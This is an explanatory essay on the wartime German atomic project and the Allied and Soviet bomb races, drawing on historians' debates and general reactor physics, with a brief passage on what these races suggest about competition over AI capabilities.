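# The German and Soviet atomic bomb races and what they suggest about AI

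## What were the two races, and what links them?

The atomic bomb came out of two overlapping races between states. From 1939 to 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada worked to build a bomb before Nazi Germany could. The Soviet Union then worked to end the American monopoly demonstrated at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and tested its own bomb four years later. In a common account, fear of a German bomb led to the American bomb, which in turn led to the Soviet one. How well that account holds depends on decisions made in a handful of capitals, which are hard to understand without some physics because the physics determined what a bomb would cost.

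### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons (the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei) and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled from Germany to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which they called fission. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) puts this energy at roughly 200 million electron volts per split, compared with a few electron volts for a molecule of burning paper.

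Each split also releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, which can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. The course of the reaction depends on how many new fissions each fission causes, a number physicists write as $k$. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If it is above 1, the reaction grows as $k^n$ over $n$ generations, so at $k = 2$ about eighty generations would be enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the explosion blows the material apart before that can happen. By Nagamiya's figures, only about 1.4 per cent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb underwent fission.

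Neutrons that escape through the surface of the metal don't split any atoms. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The smallest amount that can keep a chain reaction going is called the critical mass. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) puts the critical mass of a bare sphere at 48 kilograms for uranium-235 and 10 kilograms for plutonium-239. Designers can use less if they wrap the core in metal that reflects neutrons back, or compress it with explosives.

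Natural uranium will not explode, however much of it is piled together. It is mainly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. There are two ways to get around this problem.

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so any method has to exploit their difference in weight, which is about one per cent. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes the methods that American scientists were studying by 1940. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a stream of charged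 uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more. Two other methods used centrifuges and hot and cold pipes. All of them worked in theory, but with the laboratory equipment of 1940, a single electromagnetic instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

The other way is to make plutonium, an element heavier than uranium that also sustains an explosive chain reaction. This takes a reactor, which the scientists of the time called a pile. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, explains how a reactor can run on unenriched uranium. Lumps of natural uranium sit inside a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. A slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus than to be absorbed by a given uranium-238 nucleus, which is enough to make up for the scarcity of uranium-235.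 Some of the uranium-238 does absorb neutrons, and it then decays into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and extract it.

This route still required enormous reactors and chemical works that could handle intensely radioactive material, though several American physicists had hoped it would be cheaper than enrichment. The first pile to sustain a chain reaction, an experimental one that Enrico Fermi's group started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, held about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite. The production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, ran at 250 megawatts.

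All this produced very little material. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the deliveries from declassified graphs. By 7 October 1944 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had received 2.6 kilograms of enriched uranium. It had 26 kilograms by early March 1945 and 64 by 17 July, the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. There would not have been enough for a second bomb of the same design until mid-September. Plutonium arrived about as slowly, rising from 0.7 kilograms in mid-April to about 22 in early August, but a plutonium bomb of the Nagasaki type needed only 6.2.

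The bomb was mostly a construction project. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the $1.89 billion the United States spent on the bomb up to the end of 1945 went on plants for making bomb material, and 4 per cent on Los Alamos. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) estimates that the project employed between 500,000 and 600,000 people. Good physicists were necessary but far from sufficient. Several governments paid for respectable nuclear research groups at little expense. To get a bomb, a government had to commit itself to a crash programme, a state project with top priority and little concern for cost, before anyone knew whether the plants would work. The history of both races is mainly about what could persuade a government to take that gamble.

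### Four states

Germany was the first to start an organised effort. In April 1939 two groups of scientists wrote separately to the authorities in Berlin about the uses of fission, and by September the army had taken control of the research. This was the Uranium Project, whose scientists are often called the Uranium Club. It never went beyond research, and Gosling judges that it was little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning.

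In Britain, Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum in March 1940 arguing that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would make a bomb that an aircraft could carry. A government committee code-named MAUD took up the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, with a critical mass of around ten kilograms, and could be ready in about two years. That mass was optimistic. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), a Los Alamos paper, puts the true figure for a bare sphere near the high end of the committee's range. Still, the report gave Washington a specific plan from people it trusted. Britain was being bombed and was short of money, so it could not build the plants. It merged its programme with the American one in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), whose preamble calls duplicate plants on both sides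 of the Atlantic an "improvident use of war resources".

The American programme had begun with a letter in August 1939, in which Albert Einstein, prompted by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on uranium bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the government's first funding was $6,000. Large sums followed only after the MAUD report and the American entry into the war. In August 1942 the army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, and General Leslie Groves ran it from September.

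The Soviet Union stopped its nuclear research when Germany invaded in June 1941 and restarted it fifteen months later. The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The decree led to Laboratory No. 2, a small Moscow institute under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, writes that the work grew during the war but Stalin made it a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima. By the late 1940s it involved hundreds of thousands of people, counting construction workers, many of them prisoners. The first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, was a plutonium weapon similar in structure to the Nagasaki bomb, as the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* notes.

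Most of the American and British dates below come from Gosling's chronology, and most of the German ones come from Reed. The Soviet dates come from the 1942 decree, the order that the State Defense Committee (1945) issued two weeks after Hiroshima, and Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (2009).

| Date | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Germany | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
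| April 1939 | Germany | Scientists alert the education ministry and the army; uranium research begins |
| October 1939 | United States | Roosevelt hears Einstein's letter and sets up a uranium committee |
| March 1940 | Britain | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | Britain | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
| January 1942 | United States | Roosevelt approves the effort to produce a bomb |
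| June 1942 | Germany | Albert Speer, the armaments minister, approves only limited work |
| August 1942 | United States | The army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District |
| 28 September 1942 | Soviet Union | Decree No. 2352 restarts uranium research |
| May 1945 | Germany | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | United States | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | United States | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
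| 20 August 1945 | Soviet Union | Stalin creates the Special Committee, under Lavrenty Beria, to run the bomb programme |
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet Union | RDS-1 explodes at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan |

### The two-link claim

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker (2024) links the two races about as strongly as anyone does. He finds it "difficult to imagine" the United States putting so much labour and money into so futuristic a weapon without the German project and credible reports that it existed, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He concludes that without the threat of a German bomb there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

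Walker's claim is about scale and timing. He does not deny that somebody would have built a bomb eventually, and his claim is compatible with a small Soviet laboratory already being at work in 1943. Evidence against the American link would show that Washington would have paid for the plants anyway, perhaps because the British had shown that a bomb was feasible and no great power at war wanted to be without one. The Soviet link would fail if Stalin would have ordered a crash programme on much the same schedule based on his spies' reports alone. Both links are judgements about what particular leaders would have done, which nobody can test directly, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

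Walker says that the German work mattered for how others perceived it, not for what the scientists did. The American fear might have taken hold even without a German project, though it might not have lasted six years. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the news that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission was enough to cause considerable alarm in the United States. That news arrived in January 1939, about three months before Germany had any uranium programme.

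### When does a race feed itself?

Two links make a chain. People who talk about an arms race usually mean something stronger, in which each side's effort keeps pushing up the other's. A self-reinforcing race, in the sense used here, has to meet three conditions:

1. One side acts on a belief about a rival, whether or not the belief is true.
2. Its action becomes visible to that rival or to a third state.
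3. The response raises the first side's effort again.

The mention of a third state reflects what happened in 1945. The United States armed against Germany, but Germany surrendered three months before Hiroshima, and the country that responded to the bomb was the Soviet Union, an American wartime ally. Walker's two links, if they hold, cover the belief and the response to it, but not whether that response affected the United States in turn. The loop closes only if the Soviet programme made Washington do more than it would otherwise have done. The obvious place to look is the period after 23 September 1949, when President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. If American effort would have grown at the same rate anyway, the 1940s saw two large programmes, one of which set off the other, but no spiral.

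The two races also began with very different knowledge of the rival's programme. In 1942 American leaders could not see inside the German programme and greatly overestimated it, so to the extent that Walker is right, a mistaken estimate drove the Manhattan Project. In August 1945 Stalin faced a weapon that had just destroyed two cities, and the Soviet crash programme looks like a race set off by a demonstration, meaning an open proof, by test, use or announcement, that a capability works.

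This difference affects what might have slowed each race. Reliable intelligence about the German laboratories in 1942 would have removed much of the Allies' reason to hurry. Better intelligence would not have calmed Stalin, because the American lead was real and knowing more about it would only have strengthened the case for catching up. If anything could have slowed the Soviet program, it was a change in how the United States used or revealed the bomb, or some agreement to control it.

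A mistaken estimate isn't necessarily a foolish one. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Ruhl and Belfield borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly matches the dangers a state actually faces. The Manhattan Project was suboptimal in this sense given what the Germans were doing, but it may not have been given what Allied leaders could have known at the time.

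People who write about AI cite the German case because, as Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* argues, well-meaning and very able people can talk themselves into racing a rival who is not racing. They cite the Soviet case because a rival that had been moving slowly might start a crash programme if a company or government openly showed a decisive AI capability, one that would give its holder a large and lasting military or political advantage.

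## How close was Germany to a bomb?

Germany entered the war in September 1939 with a head start in nuclear research. That June, its army had opened the world's first military office for nuclear physics, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). But when Germany surrendered, its scientists had not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, taken enrichment beyond the laboratory, or obtained a sample of plutonium to study. Historians agree that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but they still argue about whether it could have come closer and whether its scientists wanted to.

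### The army takes over

Army Ordnance, the office that developed the German army's weapons, brought the country's leading nuclear scientists together twice in September 1939. It put Kurt Diebner, one of its own physicists, in charge. It asked Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and probably the best theoretical physicist left in the country, to work out how fission could provide energy. The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, went to the United States rather than become a German citizen, and Diebner replaced him. According to *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), the managers of the society that owned the institute objected to a director of such modest scientific standing, but not to nuclear weapons research there.

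Heisenberg delivered his theory in two reports, in December 1939 and February 1940. He wrote that a reactor could run on natural uranium if the moderator was heavy water or very pure carbon, and that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive "several powers of ten" stronger than any other. Popp and de Klerk explain that he was right about the explosive but for the wrong reason. He pictured a bomb as a reactor running out of control on slow neutrons, whereas a real bomb uses fast neutrons.

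In July 1940 Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor would also breed a new explosive element, which he took to be element 93. An American paper that reached Berlin that summer showed that element 93 soon decays into the much longer-lived element 94, plutonium. By the late summer of 1940 the Germans knew in theory about both enrichment and plutonium. In 1941 Weizsäcker drafted a reactor patent application that explained how the reactor's product could be used as an explosive. Walker's team found the draft among papers the Soviet army had taken in 1945.

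The project stayed small, with fewer than a hundred people spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. Universities and research institutes went on paying most of their salaries. Heisenberg's reactor group in Leipzig consisted of the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife (a lawyer), and one technician. Karl Becker, the chemist who headed Army Ordnance, killed himself in April 1940 during a row over ammunition supplies, and his successor, Emil Leeb, took little interest in research. Erich Schumann, who ran the research department, used to call the uranium work "atomic nonsense". In 1941 the army drafted ten of the Berlin institute's younger employees, including nearly all the doctoral students working on uranium.

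### Graphite or heavy water?

The first attempt at a chain reaction failed for lack of uranium. In the spring of 1940 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide from industry to use as a moderator and asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they had. He got 185 kilograms of uranium oxide but would have needed at least 12 tonnes, according to a recent calculation that Popp and de Klerk cite.

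The choice between graphite and heavy water has attracted far more attention. For decades the usual story was that Germany rejected graphite, its best moderator, because of a botched measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a figure too high for it to serve as a moderator. Heisenberg later blamed the result on air trapped between Bothe's blocks.

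Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reran the experiment on a computer. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that an atom presents to a passing neutron, in units called barns. Bothe could not measure this directly. He measured the diffusion length $L$, roughly how far neutrons got through a sphere of graphite, and calculated the absorption cross section from it:

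$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume and $\sigma_s$ is the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off an atom. Bothe took $\sigma_s$ to be 4 barns, following the best-known measurement of the day, but the modern value is 4.93. Since $\sigma_s$ is in the denominator, his low value raised the absorption to 9.2 thousandths of a barn instead of 7.7. Enrico Fermi's group in the United States relied on the same faulty measurement, so its figures were also about 20 per cent too high.

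Even after the error is corrected, German graphite still absorbed too many neutrons. Pure carbon absorbs about 3.2 thousandths of a barn. The graphite that Fermi used to complete the Chicago pile absorbed 4.1, and Bothe's, the purest that Siemens made in quantity, absorbed 7.7. Impurities therefore absorbed about five times as many neutrons in the German graphite as in the American. The main impurity was boron, and a few parts per million were enough to cause the problem. The air gaps that Heisenberg suggested can't have been responsible, since as little as one per cent of air would have raised the figure to 17.7.

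Bothe did misread his result in one respect. He thought the carbon itself was absorbing the neutrons, because he had burned some of the graphite and found little absorption in the ash, but most of the boron had escaped during the burning. Fermi ran the same test in the same month and was just as puzzled. The Americans solved the problem by finding an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and baking the graphite in hotter furnaces. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelworks were short of coke of every kind. The officials who reviewed the project for the army in February 1942 knew about the boron, and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

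Popp and de Klerk, however, argued in 2023 that the army had no compelling reason to give up graphite. They cited a 1980 calculation by the reactor physicist Lothar Koester, who found that a large enough pile of Bothe's graphite would have worked, and a 1947 letter in which Siemens claimed that it could have supplied purer graphite. Park and colleagues reply that such a pile would have been impractically large, and that hotter furnaces drive off metals but leave the boron. Popp and de Klerk have since changed their minds. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026), which they wrote with the physicist Cameron Reed, calls the choice of heavy water correct. The timing remains a puzzle, because the paper dates the army's choice to May 1940, eight months before the measurement that is supposed to explain it, and no known document records the decision.

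Germany got its heavy water from Norway, which it had occupied in April 1940. The world's only large heavy-water plant was there, producing it as a by-product of making hydrogen for fertiliser, and Germany took the heavy water without paying. Output was 10 kilograms a month at first. Harteck developed a process that eventually raised it to 180, but the Germans dropped plans to expand further in Norway because they feared sabotage, and they never built a full-scale plant at home. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the last of the Norwegian heavy water, killing eighteen people according to MiGFlug's *Hitler’s Bomb Died on a Frozen Plateau*.

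### The decisions of 1942

Enrichment went worse than reactor research. Harteck and his colleague Wilhelm Groth began with a tall tube, hot on one side and cold on the other, in which light and heavy molecules drift apart. The tube had worked well for other gases but hardly separated anything in uranium hexafluoride, the only practical uranium gas, and they gave it up in the autumn of 1941. They turned to centrifuges, which most enrichment plants use today, but material shortages and Allied bombing held them back. Jesse Beams, the American physicist whose centrifuge design they had borrowed, inspected their results after the war. He judged that in 1945 they were still far behind where the Americans had been at the end of 1943, when the Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges.

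By then the army had long since lost interest. In December 1941 Soviet reserves pushed the Germans back outside Moscow, and the quick war Hitler had planned became a long one. Schumann told the scientists that Army Ordnance now had to concentrate on work that would produce results within about nine months. A February 1942 review of the uranium research praised element 94 as a future explosive in its introduction, but its technical chapters, which drew on about 140 secret reports, contained no work on element 94 or on fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons. The army handed the project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

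Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, points out that Germany and the United States settled on opposite courses between autumn 1941 and mid-1942. The Germans concluded that a bomb would be too difficult to make before the war ended. The Americans expanded their programme because they thought a bomb could be decisive in a long war. The two sides were then roughly level in reactor physics. Döpel and Heisenberg measured a small net gain of neutrons in their Leipzig pile in the spring of 1942, and Fermi got a comparable result that summer.

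In June 1942 the scientists met Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, and several generals, some of whom had become interested in a bomb. Speer offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones. Cyclotrons accelerate charged particles along a spiral path, and without a working reactor they were the only way to make even a trace of plutonium. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germans lacked experience with them. Popp and de Klerk call this answer nonsensical, since Bothe was already building one and Wolfgang Gentner, a physicist in his group, had learned in California how to build them. Speer came away convinced that Germany would not have a bomb during the war, and he supported the V-2 rocket instead.

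### The last reactor

Reactor research continued for three more years, and rival groups divided up the uranium and heavy water. Karl Wirtz, who designed the Berlin experiments, said afterwards that the combined stocks would have been enough for a chain reaction. Heisenberg's group left Berlin for Haigerloch, a small town in the south-west, and built its final pile there in April 1945. *Nuclear Forensics of the B8* describes the pile as 664 cubes of uranium hanging on chains in 1,400 litres of heavy water, with a layer of graphite around the vessel.

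Heisenberg and Wirtz calculated from their measurements that an infinitely large pile of this design would have had a $k$ of 1.11, enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction. The real pile was too small, and its actual $k$ was about 0.85, according to *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg’s B-VIII Reactor* (2022). At that value, each neutron from an outside source gives rise to $1/(1-k)$, or between six and seven, neutrons before the reaction dies out. Heisenberg needed a larger pile, with more uranium and heavy water than he had. The pile also had no control rods and almost no shielding, and Popp and de Klerk doubt that anyone standing beside it would have survived a self-sustaining reaction.

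### Could Germany have built one?

Popp and colleagues tested how realistic the threat of a German bomb had been. They asked whether Germany could have found the money, labour and time that the Manhattan Project used, rather than estimating what a hypothetical German project would have needed. They also used the V-2 as a yardstick, because it showed how large a weapons project the Nazi state could sustain.

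The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project about 2 billion dollars. A mark was worth 40 cents, but the German economy was also less than half the size of the American one, so the two projects cost about the same relative to each country's economy. By that measure, the Uranium Project, which cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, cost around one two-hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. The table compares other figures for the projects; the size of the German workforce comes from Popp and de Klerk.

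| | Germany | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | fewer than 100 | about 125,000 at the peak in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | about 13.7 tonnes produced in the whole war | over 100 tonnes in one pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Heavy water | about 1.4 tonnes in the last experiment | about 30 tonnes produced by the end of 1945 |
| Cyclotrons | one large machine, running from late 1944 | nine in the United States in 1939 |

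The Uranium Project lacked priority and the industrial capacity to turn ore into pure metal, but ore itself was not the problem. Germany seized large stocks when it invaded Belgium and shipped home some 370 tonnes of uranium oxide, none of which went to the project.

Popp and colleagues rule out a uranium bomb. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, 50 per cent more than the V-2 programme at the 1940 exchange rate, and had produced enough uranium for only one bomb by August 1945. Allied bombers could hardly have missed plants of that size in Germany. Electricity was probably a smaller obstacle than the paper implies. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge used almost 1 per cent of American electricity output, equal to about 3 per cent of Germany's. That is a heavy load, but a government that wanted a bomb badly enough could have supplied it.

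Plutonium looks less hopeless. The reactors and chemical works at Hanford cost about $390 million, roughly half as much as the V-2 program. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, and a Nagasaki-type bomb needs about 6 kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor would make 75 grams a day and need 80 days to make enough for one bomb, plus time for the fuel to cool and for chemists to extract the plutonium. Hanford's three 250-megawatt reactors could make that much in 11 days.

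But 100 megawatts was far beyond anything in Germany. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in May 1944, held 6.3 tonnes of heavy water and ran at 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making enough plutonium for a bomb would take more than seventy years. Even at its best rate of 180 kilograms of heavy water a month, Harteck's process would have needed almost three years to fill that small reactor.

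The remaining constraint was time. The plutonium route became known in the summer of 1940, and Germany would have needed bombs by about June 1944 to stop the Allied landings in France. That left four years, while the Allies needed more than five to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to their first test. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940 and hardly anything had gone wrong. It would also have had to put reactors and chemical works underground, probably using prisoners as workers. About 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2, and a third of them died.

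In the summer of 1940, Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for an atomic bomb. Nobody there had produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which Frisch and Peierls had written in a few days that spring. Without such a paper, officials had no basis for committing billions of marks. On this account, Germany never started a bomb programme that could have failed.

If the mid-1940 cut-off is right, Germany had lost its chance about eighteen months before Roosevelt approved the effort to produce an American bomb. But the cut-off assumes, with hindsight, that a German bomb had to be ready in 1944 to matter. Nobody in Washington in 1942 knew when the war in Europe would end, and a German project that started late could still have been dangerous if the war had lasted until 1947.

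Some writers, most famously Rainer Karlsch in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), claim that Germany secretly tested nuclear devices near the end of the war. Popp and colleagues reject this claim because the fusion devices Karlsch describes could not have worked, and because the Alsos Mission, the American unit that searched German laboratories, found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

### Did the scientists try?

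Walker, whose 1989 history is still the standard account, has long argued that the wartime work was a weapons programme and that the scientists knew what they were doing. In his latest book, he says that whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state never made the huge industrial effort a bomb required, but he thinks the scientists did try, in the sense that they worked as hard as they could with the resources they had.

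Popp and colleagues accept the statement about the state but reject the claim that the scientists worked as hard as they could. Scientists working that hard, they argue, would have studied plutonium once they knew of it, pressed for cyclotrons, and calculated a critical mass. Walker cites Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, as someone who tried hard to make plutonium samples, but they answer that Hahn had no chance of detecting any with his equipment. In a review, Reed also objects to Walker's claim that nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive grasp of bomb physics by mid-1942 either, because British and American committees had by then analysed critical mass, explosive yield and the danger of a bomb going off too early.

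Part of this disagreement is only about the choice of a verb. The critics have the stronger case on bomb physics, since the army's own review contains none. Walker's case is stronger on intentions, because men who told the army about a new explosive and put it in a patent application were not hiding the idea from their government. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for judging how dangerous Germany was, because both sides accept that no industrial effort ever began.

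### Farm Hall and the sabotage story

In the summer of 1945 the British detained ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and hid microphones in the walls. On 6 August the detainees heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg's first reaction was that some American "dilettante" had fooled his own government. When he tried to work out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, he got it badly wrong, and Popp and de Klerk take this as proof that he had never done the calculation before. The transcript is a little less clear, because Hahn objected on the spot that Heisenberg had once told him very little was needed. Walker attributes much of the confusion to shock and a lack of information.

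The talk then turned to why Germany had no bomb. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker proposed a more flattering explanation, that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said at once that he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, told Diebner that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them.

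Weizsäcker's version nevertheless reached the public. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk, who had interviewed him and Heisenberg, published a bestseller claiming that German physicists had conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Jungk later called his book an example of wishful thinking. *Divergent Stories in the History of Physics*, a journal editorial, reports that Heisenberg's claim to have planned sabotage has lost favour with historians.

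They have several reasons. No wartime document records such a plan, while wartime reports and Weizsäcker's patent application promote the explosive. The story took shape in the days after Hiroshima, among men who had just learned that their rivals had outdone them and had good reason to distance themselves from Hitler. At least one of them later tampered with the evidence. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) recounts that Bagge and Diebner published an edited version of Bagge's Farm Hall diary, which suggested that the Germans had never seriously thought about building a bomb. In the original, Bagge complained that some of the country's best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium-235. The decisions of 1942 also make sense without sabotage, because both officials and scientists thought that a bomb would come too late.

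The transcripts can't settle the matter alone. The British transcribed only the passages they thought important and reused the recording discs, and little survives except an English translation. Popp and de Klerk have revived a milder version of the idea. They list a dozen oddities that slowed the project, including the uranium that Harteck never got, Heisenberg's refusal of Speer's cyclotrons, and his efforts to keep the cyclotron in occupied Copenhagen from being moved to Germany. They argue that this cannot be coincidence, and that Heisenberg and even Army Ordnance avoided visible success so that no politician would order a bomb. But neglect would have left much the same evidence, because a project that hardly anyone expected to produce a weapon would also have gone short of uranium, equipment and ambition. In their 2026 paper with Reed, Popp and de Klerk no longer press the argument,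 and write of the scientists' motives that "we will never know".

### What Germany knew about the Allied project

German intelligence picked up fragments of information about the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, looks for evidence of this in the Farm Hall transcripts. Heisenberg had an informant in Switzerland who once correctly reported that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. In the summer of 1944, an official asked Heisenberg about a rumour that the Americans would drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Weizsäcker remembered a 1940 letter in which an acquaintance mentioned separating isotopes for General Electric. Nobody seems to have connected these reports. Hahn recalled at Farm Hall that British and American journals had stopped publishing on uranium fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had concluded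 from the same silence in 1942 that the Americans must have a secret project.

The most telling document is a February 1945 report by J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, on questions that Germany had sent to an agent in the United States whom the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water, how their laboratories protected people from neutrons, and what coverings they used for uranium rods. They asked nothing about enrichment, and they evidently did not know that the big American reactors used graphite. Wellerstein interprets these as questions from someone trying to build a reactor, with no idea that the Americans had nearly finished a bomb.

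The Germans feared an Allied bomb less than the Allies feared a German one, because German scientists believed they were ahead. They expected the victors to want their reactor research after the war. They had also concluded that Germany couldn't build a bomb before the war ended, which made it easy to assume that nobody else could. Allied scientists had found early on that a bomb was feasible, and they naturally assumed that Heisenberg knew this too.

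One person, the science editor Paul Rosbaud, did raise the possibility. According to Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos Mission, in February 1945 Rosbaud asked Walther Gerlach, who had become the project's administrator, whether American, British or Russian scientists might know more than Gerlach did. By then, Hanford was already sending its first plutonium to Los Alamos. Wellerstein speculates that the conversation may have led to the questions that reached the FBI.

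## Why did the Allies believe Germany was ahead, and did that belief drive the Manhattan Project?

Like the Germans, American scientists in 1942 believed that Germany was ahead, though they knew hardly anything about its project. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, reports that the scientists' estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to three years.

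### The letter of 1939

Szilard had been thinking about nuclear explosives for longer than almost anyone. In 1934, the year after he moved to London, he applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He added in an amendment that with enough of the right element he could "produce an explosion", though he did not yet know which element. By the summer of 1939 he was in New York, uranium looked like the right element, and he wanted to warn Roosevelt. He knew he had little influence in Washington, so he drafted a letter for Einstein, an old friend and fellow inventor, to sign.

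*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) is mostly about American research and where to find uranium ore. Einstein called a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but bombs "much less certain", and thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He mentioned Germany only in the last two sentences. He wrote that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German foreign ministry official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

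Both facts were right, but they were weak evidence of a bomb project, because a government might hoard uranium simply as a precaution. *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016) describes how Henry Tizard, a senior British defence scientist, urged his own government to keep uranium out of German hands even though Britain had no bomb programme at the time.

Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in October 1939 through the economist Alexander Sachs, who recalled the president agreeing that the aim was to see "that the Nazis don't blow us up". Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, promised only a board to look into uranium. Houghton cites Groves's estimate that by November 1941, more than two years after the letter, the government had spent about $300,000 on fission research. This slow start suggests that a warning about Germany was not enough on its own to set off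 a crash programme.

### An argument that needed no evidence

Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, admitted that they had no information about German work on a bomb, but still argued for a British one. They reasoned that a German could have had the same idea, since all the relevant data were in print. A plant for separating uranium-235 could be too small to attract attention, so Britain might never find out. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had the weapon, because separating the uranium would take months even if all went well.

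This reasoning applies to any capable enemy, whatever that enemy is doing. But two of its steps relied on a severe underestimate of the critical size. Frisch and Peierls put it at about a pound of uranium-235, roughly a hundredth of the true figure for a bare sphere. At that size, a modest and well-hidden plant might make enough for a bomb in months, so a British bomb looked easy and a German bomb looked close and hard to detect. In reality, making enough took the huge works at Oak Ridge and more than two years.

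Frisch and Peierls also thought it possible that nobody in Germany had yet realised why they should separate the isotopes. They concluded that Britain should keep the idea secret, because a rumour might lead a German scientist to it. But Heisenberg had already told the German army about uranium-235.

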